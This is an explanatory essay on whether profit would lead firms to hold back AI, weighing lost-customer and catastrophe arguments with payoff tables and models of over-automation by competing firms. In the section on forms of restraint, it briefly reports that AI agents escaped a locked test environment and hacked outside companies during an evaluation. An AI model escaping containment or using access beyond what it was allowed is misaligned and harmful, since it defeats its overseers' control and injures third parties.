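# Would profit lead firms to restrain AI development, and would competition undo that restraint?

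## What is the argument that profit would make firms hold AI back?

Companies build and buy artificial intelligence because they expect to make money from it. Some people argue that, past some level of capability, further progress would cost companies more than it earned them, so they would have a selfish reason to stop, even without law or conscience. The usual reply is that this gives any one company little reason to stop while its competitors carry on. The dispute became practical in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The leaders of several rival companies soon voiced support, as Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). The two economists then asked when firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government to make them.

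The plainest statement of the argument is a short essay on the technology website HackerNoon, *The economic disincentive in letting AI evolve beyond a critical threshold*. It is much simpler than their mathematics and runs roughly as follows.

1. Chains of customers end in human beings. Lam Research makes machinery for chip manufacturers, who sell chips to makers of cars and electronics, who sell to people.
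2. AI may come to outperform people long before people evolve into anything more capable. It went from early expert systems to ChatGPT in 50 or 60 years, while our species is about 300,000 years old.
3. Once AI outperforms people, companies will find it impractical to employ people instead.
4. Much of the population, perhaps all of it, then loses its work and its income. By step 1, companies lose their own source of income too.
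5. Companies therefore have an economic reason to keep AI from evolving without restraint.

A comparison with industrialisation supports the third step. Machines replaced farm hands, but the new industries needed people for logistics and accounting. The argument seems to be that a sufficiently capable AI would take the new jobs too.

The essay's author also concedes that if people broadly agreed on a measurable level to which AI could evolve, they could keep an economy in which human beings still had a part, but that such a limit would go against the interests of a free market. This weakens the argument that profit would restrain firms. If every company already had its own reason to stop at the threshold, the free market would produce the limit without any agreement. The author ends by reassuring readers that AI able to surpass people in all fields is very unlikely any time soon. That reassurance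 is less convincing now, because by September 2026, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's leaders and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia were openly invoking the arrival of artificial general intelligence.

### Developers, adopters and three kinds of loss

An argument from the interests of "corporations", like the essay's, needs to specify which firms it means, because they are in very different positions. A *developer* builds advanced AI models, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do. An *adopter* uses AI in its own business, like a bank that hands its customer service to a chatbot. The bank decides how many of its staff to replace, but it has no say over how capable next year's models will be. The developer does have a say, but it employs hardly any of the people whose wages are at stake. So the firms that would lose customers first are mostly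 not the firms that could limit how capable AI becomes.

"Loss" needs the same care, because people run together three different claims about what firms stand to lose.

In the lost-customers version, which is HackerNoon's, AI hurts the firms that adopt it. Replaced employees are also customers, and unless they find income elsewhere, every firm that depends on workers' spending sells less. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models this version mathematically. In the model, the technology comes from outside the firms, and each firm chooses what fraction of its workforce to replace. Restraint here means keeping employees and does not directly involve the *capability frontier*, the level of the most capable AI model in existence at a given time.

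In the lost-revenue version of the argument, AI developers may sell less if their customers, both adopters and households, have less to spend. But developers also collect part of what adopters used to pay in wages, so the net effect on a developer is harder to determine than the effect on a bank. Even without unemployment, pushing the frontier can reduce a developer's current sales. Its chips can serve paying customers, train stronger models or support safety research, and Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that computing power used for one of these is unavailable for the others.

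In the catastrophe version, everyone loses everything, including the firms. Fudenberg and Koh model two developers whose profits both end permanently if a disaster strikes. This version doesn't depend on wages or on where chains of customers end. It uses only the second of HackerNoon's steps, the one about AI outperforming people. Some people who build AI take the danger seriously. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent, Axios reported.

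The *threshold*, the level of capability past which further advances would harm the firms themselves, also differs between versions of the argument. In the version about lost customers, it is roughly the point where AI becomes a cheaper substitute for most employees. In the version about catastrophe, it is the point where developers can no longer control what they have built. AI could cross either threshold first, and a firm with good reason to stop at one might have no reason to stop at the other.

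### What holding back can mean

*Restraint*, a firm's choice to do less than it could, takes several forms that matter differently to the argument. A developer can slow its research, as Anthropic did in November 2026 when it postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Amodei calling the delay very substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A developer can also finish a model and withhold it from sale, or sell it and restrict what customers may do with it. A firm that adopts AI rather than developing it can only limit its own use.

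Slowing research and withholding a finished model are easy to confuse because customers see no new model in either case. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified level of capability come into existence within a jurisdiction. Under that definition, a developer that completes a powerful model but withholds it has not paced development.

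The form of restraint that matters depends on the loss in question. A model that the developer never releases replaces nobody at the bank, so withholding it or restricting its use would be enough to protect the bank's customers. Withholding a model offers much less protection against catastrophe, because it can do harm while it is still being tested. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. This happened during an evaluation that involved no customers.

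The HackerNoon article describes a level that AI never passes, which is stricter than any delay. Developers who now speak of restraint generally mean something weaker. Amodei wrote in September that pacing means taking adequate time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm it, not halting training or technical progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". A firm could find it profitable to slow down but not to accept a permanent ceiling.

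### The group and the single firm

Even if one of these losses is real, and firms as a group would be richer if they all stopped, a single firm might not be richer if it stopped alone. The difference comes from *externalities*, which are costs or benefits of a firm's action that fall on others and so don't enter the firm's own calculation. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of a car with defective brakes, which can injure pedestrians as well as the buyer.

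The externalities that matter here fall on other firms. When a firm replaces workers who were also customers, its rivals lose sales, which is a *demand externality*. When a developer speeds up and makes a catastrophe more likely, other developers bear part of the added risk. Gan calls that part the *hazard externality*. The public would also be harmed, and in a catastrophe far more than the firms, but that harm matters to an argument from profit only where it affects the firms' profits.

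A small example shows how the demand externality can defeat restraint. Two equal firms, A and B, sell to the same households, and each earns 10. Either can save 3 by replacing its staff with AI, but its former employees then spend 4 less, so each firm loses 2 in sales. The numbers are illustrative, and whether spending would really fall by more than firms save is a separate question. Each cell lists Firm A's profit first.

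| | Firm B keeps its staff | Firm B replaces its staff |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps its staff** | 10, 10 | 8, 11 |
| **Firm A replaces its staff** | 11, 8 | 9, 9 |

A does better by replacing its staff whether B keeps its own (11 against 10) or replaces them (9 against 8). Replacement is therefore a *dominant strategy*, the better choice whatever the other firm does. The same holds for B, so both replace their staff and end with 9, although both could have had 10. This outcome is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither firm can gain by changing its own choice alone. The game is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would gain from mutual restraint. Neither firm in the table has made a mistake or lacks information. A single owner of both would keep the staff, because the total would be 20 rather than 18. Hemenway Falk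 and Tsoukalas derive the same result for any number of competing firms above a critical level.

Now suppose there are two developers and a risk of catastrophe. A developer earns 10 when it is level with its rival, 16 when it is ahead and 6 when it is behind. If one or both of them *race*, meaning that they develop AI as fast as they can, there is an even chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. If only one races, it can expect to earn 8 (half of 16) and its rival 3 (half of 6). If both race, they stay level and each can expect 5 (half of 10).

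| | Developer B holds back | Developer B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer A holds back** | 10, 10 | 3, 8 |
| **Developer A races** | 8, 3 | 5, 5 |

Neither party has a dominant strategy here. If B holds back, A prefers to hold back too (10 against 8), because a lead is not worth an even chance of ruin. If B races, A prefers to race (5 against 3), because holding back would not remove the danger and A would lose its position. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria: both hold back, or both race. This is an *assurance game*, or stag hunt, in which each party prefers restraint as long as it expects the other to hold back.

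Trust can change the outcome in the developers' table but not in the employers'. Askell and colleagues assume that a firm cooperates when the payoffs from cooperating, weighted by the probability that the other firm cooperates, exceed those from defecting. Under that rule, each developer holds back if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. Each employer earns an extra 1 by replacing staff however much it trusts the other, so an unenforceable promise would not change its choice. Askell and colleagues add that any change to the payoffs or probabilities that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but only some changes that solve a stag hunt would solve a prisoner's dilemma.

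The type of harm, whether lost customers or catastrophe, does not by itself determine whether developers face a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, however. If the chance of disaster for the same two developers falls from one half to one tenth, racing alone yields an expected 14.4, more than the 10 from mutual restraint, and racing becomes the dominant strategy. Mutual racing yields 9, so both would still be better off holding back. With these payoffs, the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma when the risk of disaster falls below 37.5 percent. Two people could therefore agree that racing is dangerous and that everyone would gain by slowing down, but still disagree about which game the developers are playing.

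### The reply from competition

Those who doubt that profit will restrain AI can accept all the losses and still argue that a firm cannot escape them by stopping alone. If it stops, its rivals continue, the jobs disappear or the disaster happens anyway, and the firm has given up its customers and its place at the frontier. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published in July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the same argument about states in September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Axios described the developers' position as the classic prisoner's dilemma, in which AI may be safer if everyone slows down together but whoever slows alone risks defeat. That description fits the assurance game equally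 well, because it leaves out whether a developer would still race if it were sure that the others had slowed, which distinguishes the two games.

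## Would replacing workers with AI shrink the demand that firms depend on?

The lost-customers version of the argument depends on who, if anyone, would buy what displaced workers can no longer afford. *Who's Gonna Buy All the AI Stuff?*, a column on Senator Bernie Sanders's website, treats that question as a riddle and complains that neither Amodei nor Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has tried to solve it.

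Economists have argued over this question for two centuries. In 1819 the Swiss economist Sismondi warned that industry could produce more than poorly paid workers were able to buy, and Thomas Malthus raised a similar worry a year later. Both held early forms of *underconsumption theory*, the view that an economy can slump because households consume too little of what it produces. The standard answer, known as Say's law after the French economist Jean-Baptiste Say, is that producing goods also creates the income to buy them. The wages a firm stops paying become profit, lower prices or payments to suppliers, so someone still has the money, but they may not spend it. In 1889 A. F. Mummery and John Hobson blamed slumps on excessive saving, and John Maynard Keynes later built a theory of unemployment around the gap between what people want to save and what firms want to invest.

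Martin Ford applied the argument to automation in *The Lights in the Tunnel* and *Rise of the Robots*. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* (Imas 2026) quotes his claim that once machines do enough of the work, a mass-market economy "must ultimately go into decline", because people who depend on their jobs for income are "the same individuals who buy the products produced". It follows that mass-market firms would lose their present customers, but the economy would decline only if nobody else spent the money that used to go on wages.

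### Who buys what an economy produces

Wages pay for much of what firms sell, but owners of businesses, shares and land also spend part of their income. Firms invest by buying machines and buildings from one another, and governments buy goods and services too.

Suppose an economy produces 100 a year, leaving out taxes and foreign trade. Workers earn 60 and spend all of it on consumption. Owners receive the other 40 and consume 20. Consumption comes to 80, so investment and government spending have to make up the remaining 20.

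Now AI replaces many workers, and wages fall to 30. If the economy still produces 100, owners receive 70 and consume 35. Total consumption drops from 80 to 65, so other spending must rise from 20 to 35 to fill the gap. Consumption falls by only 15 when wages fall by 30, because owners consume half of what they gain.

If other spending stays at 20, firms cannot sell 100. They cut production, which lowers incomes, which lowers consumption again. Suppose the split of income stays at 30 percent for workers and 70 percent for owners. Consumption then equals 65 percent of output, the fixed 20 makes up the other 35 percent, and output settles at 20 ÷ 0.35, or about 57.

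| | Before AI | After, if other spending rises | After, if other spending stays at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 100 | 57 |
| Wages, all spent | 60 | 30 | 17 |
| Owners' income | 40 | 70 | 40 |
| Owners' consumption | 20 | 35 | 20 |
| Investment and government | 20 | 35 | 20 |

In the last column, output has fallen by 43 percent, but owners still receive 40. Workers bear the whole loss, which is odd for an argument about firms' self-interest.

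### Fornaro and Wolf's slump and boom

The arithmetic cannot show whether other spending would rise, because it leaves out interest rates and investment decisions. *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) includes both in a model. Making a product takes many tasks, some of which can be done by capital (machines and software), while the rest need people. Advances in AI increase the share of tasks that capital can do. Capital is cheaper in the model, so firms automate every task they can. The automated share of tasks, *J*, is also the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, and workers get the remaining 1 − *J*.

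Two further assumptions make a slump possible. The first is that workers spend all they earn, while capitalists, roughly the richest tenth of households, like holding wealth for its own sake and save a larger share of their income as they get richer. The second is that nominal wages adjust slowly, so people can remain out of work when demand falls.

Fornaro and Wolf first ask what happens if the central bank keeps the real interest rate, the rate after inflation, where it was. Income moves from people who spend to people who save, and output falls according to a simple rule:

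output after ÷ output before = *J* before ÷ *J* after

In the economists' numerical example, *J* rises from 0.40 to 0.43, so output is about 7 percent lower, although the same technology would let the economy produce 10 percent more at full employment. Investment doesn't offset the fall. Firms want more machines because machines can do more tasks, but they also expect weaker sales, which reduces the number they want, and in this scenario the two effects cancel. The economists call the size of their example "highly speculative".

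They call the firms' position the *paradox of productivity*. Each firm automates to cut its costs and sell more, but if the demand externality, which is also central to the AI Layoff Trap model, is strong enough, even the firms that automate end up selling less than before.

A firm's unit sales depend on how far automation lowers its own costs and how far total demand falls. In the numerical example, capital does a newly automated task for about 23 percent less than labour did, so a firm that automates sells about a fifth more units, even in the slump. Only firms that could not automate anything new, or had already done so, lose sales. Owners' total income does not change, as in the table above, because *J* rises by the same proportion as output falls. The full paradox is possible in this model, but only with a technology that saves firms much less money than the one in the example.

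If the central bank sets interest rates to keep everyone employed, the same advance in AI produces a boom instead. Investment drives the boom at first, as firms build the machines needed for automation. Workers initially consume less because their share of income shrinks immediately, while productivity gains take time to arrive. Their consumption later rises above its starting level because output grows enough to outweigh their smaller share.

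Two things can keep a central bank from maintaining full employment. The first is inflation. Automation reduces firms' need for workers, so full employment requires lower real wages, and when nominal wages hardly move, prices have to rise instead. A central bank that refuses to accept the inflation has to accept fewer jobs. The second is the *zero lower bound*, the point at which a central bank cannot usefully cut interest rates further because savers can hold cash rather than accept a negative return. Once the first wave of investment has passed, workers' weak consumption lowers the interest rate that full employment requires. If that rate drops below zero, the bank cannot cut that far, and the economy falls into a liquidity trap. Weak demand then reduces employment and discourages investment, which reduces the economy's capacity to produce.

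Fornaro and Wolf argue that employment subsidies could help with both problems, because they make workers cheaper for firms while raising the incomes of people who spend. Brault, Haghighi and Yang (2026) reach a similar conclusion about the role of the central bank in *Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy*. In their model, AI lowers the demand for labour in the short run and causes unemployment unless monetary policy is loose enough. They add that a central bank can only stimulate the economy as a whole, and cannot direct help to the sectors where AI displaces people.

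Fornaro and Wolf write that they "are not predicting that AI will necessarily lead to a slump", and they do not regard a slump as the most likely outcome. They also concede that their view of AI is pessimistic in one respect. If AI speeds up scientific discovery and firms expect faster growth, investment and owners' consumption may rise, which would increase demand.

### What could replace workers' spending

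Many economists would dispute the earlier assumption that wages fall. In *The AI job apocalypse is 'unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history'*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that David George, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, accuses the pessimists of the *lump-of-labour fallacy*, the belief that there is only a fixed amount of work to do. Farm machinery eliminated roughly a third of American employment in the early 20th century, and the workers moved into factories, offices and hospitals. By George's count, spreadsheets eliminated about a million bookkeeping jobs, and the economy gained about 1.5 million financial analysts. According to a summary on the website veda.ng, David Autor and three colleagues tracked job titles in US records from 1940 to 2018 and found that new kinds of work kept appearing as automation destroyed old ones.

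Andreessen Horowitz has invested billions in AI and so has an interest in this conclusion, but that doesn't make the history wrong. In every one of these cases, though, the machines left work that people could do better or more cheaply than the machines could. The premise here is that AI would leave no such work. In that case, as the economist Anton Korinek puts it in Lichtenberg's article, labour "becomes optional for the economy". The historical record is therefore good evidence that wages will not collapse soon, but weak evidence about what would happen if AI could do the new jobs as well.

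Another reply is that if AI makes goods cheaper, households can buy as much with less money. But in the example above wages halve, so prices would also have to halve for workers to buy as much as before. People with no income would gain nothing from lower prices. Imas points out that prices would not reach zero even if labour were free, because production would still use energy, land and raw materials. The reply is strong when automation is partial, but it becomes weak as automation nears completion.

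Owners might not buy enough to make up for workers' lost spending. Imas imagines an island with 100 workers and 10 owners, where everyone lives on fish and coconuts. Each owner wants no more than 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. When machines take over the fishing and harvesting, the workers earn nothing, so the island sells only 200 items a day although it could produce 10,000.

In Imas's numerical example, labour's share of income falls from 60 percent to 5 percent. Workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar they receive, and owners spend 20 cents. Prices drop by 30 percent, but people already have much of what they want, so the part of consumption that doesn't depend on income rises only from 38 to 40. Output falls from 100 to about 52.

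Imas doubts that this will happen, partly because labour's share would have to collapse first. That reason is weaker than it looks, because in this model, with the other numbers unchanged, output starts to shrink once labour's share drops below about 57 percent, only three points below its starting level. Imas's other reasons are better. Rich people have always found new things to want, such as air conditioning and cosmetic surgery, and governments would probably step in before output fell very far. In the circular-flow example, taxing owners 30 and paying it to workers would restore the original pattern of spending exactly.

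In the simple version of Imas's model, savings also disappear, but in reality they can pay for investment. An economy could then sell mainly to owners and other firms. A chain of customers that runs from a toolmaker to a chipmaker to a data centre can stop there for years, rather than ending with a person as in HackerNoon's argument. The national accounts count a data centre as a final purchase, like a loaf of bread. Consumption could shrink as a share of output while total sales grew.

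Imas calculates that if labour's share fell to 5 percent, investment would have to rise from 15 percent of output to more than half to keep the economy at its old size. If the return on that investment depends on selling to households, weak consumption will eventually discourage investment too. Owners who want more computing power for its own sake, or as a form of wealth, don't need household customers. Economic logic doesn't rule out an economy driven by such owners, but firms that sell to households would do badly in it.

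### Jobs, pay and spending in 2026

So far AI has not reduced employment enough to test any of this. The clearest effect is on young people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records and found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16 percent relative to less exposed work, while employment of experienced workers held steady. Smith (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, reports that the gap had grown to 19 percent by August 2026, still without widespread displacement. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI*, similarly found that permanent hires of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations, but that firms using AI intensively did not differ significantly from others in total employment.

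Other researchers looked for harm to employment where it should be visible and did not find it. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined US unemployment in June, July and August 2026, when new graduates were looking for work. The new graduates' unemployment rate did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but had stopped searching did not change this result. An October analysis by the Yale Budget Lab also found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

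Demand depends on pay as much as on jobs, and studies disagree about which of the two AI has affected. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms adjusted mainly through employment rather than compensation. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, instead found a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth in heavily exposed occupations after 2023 and no detectable effect on employment. The two economists, who work for the investment firm Apollo, estimated the lost income at 28 billion dollars a year or more, spread over 5.8 million workers. The loss matters to those workers, many of whom are badly paid, but it is about a tenth of one percent of American households' disposable income, which is too small to deprive firms of their customers.

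The national figures show strong demand and weak pay. In the third quarter of 2026, US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent and combined spending by consumers and investing firms grew at 5.8 percent, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). AI infrastructure construction and consumer spending both contributed to this growth, Brown (2026) writes in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. Profits rose by 22.8 percent over the four quarters to mid-2026, as Batten (2026) notes in *U.S. GDP Growth in Q2 Unrevised in Second Estimate; Corporate Profits Surged*.

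Workers did less well. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that employers shed 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, and that hourly wages rose 3 percent over the year while prices rose 3.7 percent. Unemployment fell to 4 percent only because people left the labour force, which had shrunk by a million in a year. One economist whom Rainey quotes called the report "shockingly weak", while another called it "awesomely strong", arguing that nearly everyone who wants a job has one.

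Household wealth may be supporting consumer spending while real wages fall. Dean Baker, a macroeconomist, says in Xinhua's *Affluent Americans drive retail growth amid high inflation* (2026) that "wages are not driving consumption". TD Bank's *U.S. Consumer Spending Cools in September as Inflation Bites* (2026) lists strong household wealth among the supports for spending in the third quarter, when real income had stopped growing. The top fifth of earners account for 59 percent of consumer spending, according to a Moody's Analytics estimate cited by Saaka (2026) in *The Top 20% Are Carrying the U.S. Economy. Here's the Split*. Wealth doesn't fund all of that spending, since the top fifth includes many doctors, lawyers and programmers who live on salaries, and AI could replace some of them too. There were also signs in August that the gap between rich and poor households' spending was narrowing,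 although Liebergen (2026) warns in *The spending gap between wealthy and lower-income Americans may be narrowing* that borrowing may have hidden the true picture.

These conditions resemble the early phase of Fornaro and Wolf's boom, in which they expect an unusual mixture of heavy investment, fast productivity growth, a weak labour market and high inflation. The resemblance is weak evidence that such a boom has begun, because the conditions have other possible causes. TD Bank's economists blame high energy prices for eroding households' purchasing power, and a shrinking labour force would hold down job growth with or without AI. The zero lower bound is a distant problem for now. With consumer prices up 3.8 percent in the year to October, the Federal Reserve has more reason to raise interest rates than to cut them. If demand weakened while inflation stayed that high, inflation rather than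 the lower bound would keep the Fed from responding.

Consumer demand may already be slowing. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal Income and Outlays, October 2026* (2026) shows that real consumer spending was flat in October and that households saved more of their income than in September. Forecasts that Chinn (2026) collects in *Upward Revision in GDP, "Core GDP"* showed output growth slowing to 2.9 percent in the fourth quarter. Output would still be growing, though, and one month of flat spending is weak evidence about AI's effect on demand.

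### When firms as a group would lose

Firms would not necessarily earn less if workers bought less. When workers spend everything they earn, firms get back as sales what they pay in wages, so replacing workers reduces wages and sales by equal amounts. Firms' profit comes instead from what owners consume, what firms invest, and what the government spends beyond the taxes it collects. The Polish economist Michał Kalecki worked out this relation in the 1930s. It explains why owners' income stayed at 40 in the table while output collapsed.

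Total profits fall only if some of that other spending falls too. This could well happen in a deep slump, because a firm with idle machines has little reason to order more. If investment and government spending dropped from 20 to 15 in the example, owners' income would fall from 40 to 30, and output to about 43. But for that to happen, wages must fall faster than new jobs and cheaper goods can make up for, owners must save most of what they gain, investment must fail to absorb those savings, and the central bank and the government must both be unable or unwilling to respond. In 2026 American investment and profits were both rising.

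Particular firms are far more exposed than the total suggests. A discount store or a budget airline loses business when its customers lose their wages, even if sales of chips and private jets are booming. Firms A and B, which each ended up 1 poorer after both replaced their staff, could be in this position. If each stopped paying 4 in wages and started paying 1 to an AI developer, the developer gained 2 in revenue while the two firms together lost 2 in profit.

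## If firms can see the loss of demand coming, why would they not hold back?

In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. If he was right, many consumers would soon lose their wages, and companies could see it coming. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas begin *The AI Layoff Trap* with cases like this and ask why firms that foresee the loss of demand would not hold back.

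According to the paper, firms would not hold back even if they saw the loss of demand coming, because a firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving, while most of the lost sales fall on its competitors. The example of Firms A and B showed this for two firms that could automate either everything or nothing. In the full model, each firm chooses how much of its work to automate, which makes it possible to calculate how much firms over-automate.

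### How each firm decides

The model the two economists published in March 2026 has *N* identical firms in one industry. Each firm has the same number of tasks and pays either a worker or an AI supplier to do each one. Output is the same either way. The values in the last column come from one of the economists' illustrations.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *w* | Wage for one task | 1 |
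| *c* | Cost of having AI do the task | 0.30 |
| *s* = *w* − *c* | Saving from automating the task | 0.70 |
| λ | Share of workers' income that they spend on the industry's products | 0.50 |
| η | Share of lost wages that new jobs or benefits replace | 0.30 |
| ℓ = λ(1 − η)*w* | Sales the industry loses per automated task | 0.35 |
| *k* | Integration friction: how quickly further tasks become harder to automate | 1 |
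| *N* | Number of firms | 7 |

A displaced worker loses 1 in wages and recovers 0.30, for a net loss of 0.70. The worker would have spent half of that in this industry, so the industry's sales fall by 0.35.

Firms automate the easiest tasks first. Once a firm has automated a share *a* of its tasks, fitting AI into the next one costs *k* × *a*. The first task costs almost nothing to integrate, and the last costs 1, which is more than the firm would save by automating it.

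The result depends on how the industry divides its sales. The firms produce equal amounts and sell at the same price, so each collects 1/*N* of total customer spending. When one firm automates a task, that total falls by ℓ and every firm's revenue falls by ℓ/*N*. With seven firms, the firm that automates loses 0.05 in sales, and its six rivals together lose 0.30.

One more automated task therefore adds *s* − ℓ/*N* − *k* × *a* to the firm's profit. The firm continues until that amount reaches zero:

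rate each firm chooses = (*s* − ℓ/*N*) ÷ *k* = (0.70 − 0.05) ÷ 1 = 0.65

If the seven firms picked one common rate to maximise their combined profit, they would count the whole loss of 0.35 and not just a seventh of it:

rate best for all firms = (*s* − ℓ) ÷ *k* = (0.70 − 0.35) ÷ 1 = 0.35

The difference between the two is

gap = ℓ(1 − 1/*N*) ÷ *k* = 0.30

Each rate is set to 0 or 1 if its formula gives a number outside that range. In this example, firms replace 65 percent of their workers, although every firm would earn more if they all replaced 35 percent. The 35 percent figure takes no account of workers' interests. Someone who gave workers' income 30 percent of the weight and profits 70 percent would automate only 5 percent of the tasks.

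The same formulas give each firm's profit per task, compared with an industry that automates nothing:

| | The other six automate 35% | The other six automate 65% |
|---|---|---|
| **This firm automates 35%** | 0.061 | −0.029 |
| **This firm automates 65%** | 0.106 | 0.016 |

In both columns, the firm earns 0.045 more by automating 65 percent. That rate is its dominant strategy, so predicting its rivals' choices perfectly would not change its own.

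The bottom-right cell is still slightly positive, so with these numbers the firms do not ruin themselves by automating too much. They lose about three quarters of what they could have gained, a much milder outcome than the HackerNoon essay describes. Workers do far worse, with their income per task falling from 1 to about 0.76 at the lower rate and about 0.55 at the higher one.

### When every firm ends up poorer

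The outcome is worse if integration costs nothing. Suppose *k* is 0, the wage is 1 and AI costs 0.60. Five firms compete, workers spend all their income on the industry's products, and nothing replaces lost wages. Automating a task saves the firm 0.40 but costs the industry 1 in sales, of which the firm loses 0.20. Each automated task therefore adds 0.20 to the firm's profit, and since no task is harder to automate than another, the firm automates them all.

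| | The other four keep their workers | The other four automate everything |
|---|---|---|
| **This firm keeps its workers** | 0 | −0.80 |
| **This firm automates everything** | 0.20 | −0.60 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma again, and all five firms end up losing 0.60 per task.

When all the firms automate, each saves 1 in wages but loses 1 in sales, so its loss equals the 0.60 it now pays for AI. The firms therefore lose less as AI gets cheaper. If AI cost 0.79, each firm would still gain 0.01 per task by automating, but each would lose 0.79 once they all did. At a price of 0.10 each would lose 0.10, and with free AI they would lose nothing.

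This counts against the claim that firms have more to lose as AI advances. In this version of the model, they lose most when AI has only just become cheap enough to adopt.

### Monopoly and better AI

A monopolist has no rivals to share the loss of sales, so it bears all of it. With the numbers from the seven-firm illustration, a monopolist would automate 35 percent of its tasks rather than 65 percent. In the frictionless example, it would keep every worker. Two firms would also keep all their workers, since each would lose 0.50 in sales per automated task to save 0.40. With three firms, each loses only 0.33 per task, and all three replace everyone. In general, no firm automates until the number of firms exceeds ℓ/*s*, which is 2.5 in this example.

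Competition here leads firms to ignore damage that a monopolist would avoid. Ganz (2026), in *Marx, Keynes, and A.I*, links this to Marx's idea of "coercive competition", which forces each firm to do what makes sense for its own survival and undermines the conditions that all firms need.

The monopolist's restraint, though, depends on its workers also being its customers, and the illustration assumes that they spend half their income on its products. Few real industries come close to that. If workers instead spent 5 percent of their income on what their industry sells, and the other values stayed the same, a monopolist would automate 66.5 percent of its tasks and seven competing firms would automate 69.5 percent.

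A supermarket monopoly would therefore have hardly more reason to keep its cashiers than seven rival chains would, because nearly all the spending the cashiers cut after losing their jobs would have gone to landlords, carmakers, restaurants and other businesses. Restraint would benefit roughly every firm that sells to households. That group is far larger than any industry association, and no single owner controls it.

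Cheaper AI raises the automation rate that firms choose and the rate that would be best for them by the same amount, so the gap between the two stays at 0.30. The gap widens if AI produces more per task than a worker does. A firm that automates more than its rivals then has more to sell and takes a larger share of the market, which gives it another reason to automate. But its rivals do the same, and market shares end up where they started.

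Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this a *Red Queen effect*, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in place. If each firm has one unit of tasks and the industry receives 10 in spending from other sources, AI that produces 20 percent more per task than a worker raises the rate firms choose from 65 to about 89 percent. The rate that would be best if all firms adopted it stays at 35 percent, because extra output lowers the price without bringing in more money. The economists concede that customers then get more for each dollar, which their measure of the loss leaves out.

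AI can also become easier to integrate, which lowers *k*. If *k* falls from 1 to 0.65, firms automate everything, while the best common rate is 54 percent, a gap of 46 points. If *k* falls further, the gap narrows because firms have no workers left to replace, but the best common rate keeps rising. At 0.35, that rate also reaches 100 percent, so even a cartel of all seven firms would dismiss every worker.

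This is a serious problem for the lost-customers version of the argument, which works only if firms share an interest in restraint once AI can do almost any job. But AI that capable would probably be cheap and easy to integrate, and under those conditions the model's firms may have no such interest.

### Why promises between firms fail

Suppose all seven firms promise to stop at 35 percent. Any firm that breaks its promise gains 0.045 per task, whether or not the others keep theirs, so trusting each other helps them no more than it helped Firms A and B.

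A partial agreement helps, but it benefits outsiders more than members. A coalition of *M* firms that maximises its members' joint profit takes into account *M*/*N* of the lost sales. If four of the seven firms join, they cut their automation rate to 50 percent, while the other three stay at 65. Compared with an industry that automates nothing, each member then gains about 0.028 per task and each outsider about 0.046. Both gain more than the 0.016 they would without a coalition, but every member would rather be an outsider.

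Enforcing a full agreement would be hard. A firm cannot easily see how much of its rival's internal work AI does, and cheating is even harder to detect in an industry with many firms. Automation is also expensive to reverse. If a firm dismisses its support staff and rebuilds its systems around AI, retaliation by a rival next year will not bring those jobs back. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore doubt that repeated dealings would sustain the agreement, although their model cannot settle the question because it covers only a single round of decisions.

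Workers can bargain with their own employer for severance pay, which reduces automation. It makes replacing workers more expensive and leaves those who are displaced with more to spend. But most of the remaining damage falls on the owners of rival firms, who take no part in the negotiation.

### Taxes, basic income and the decision to automate

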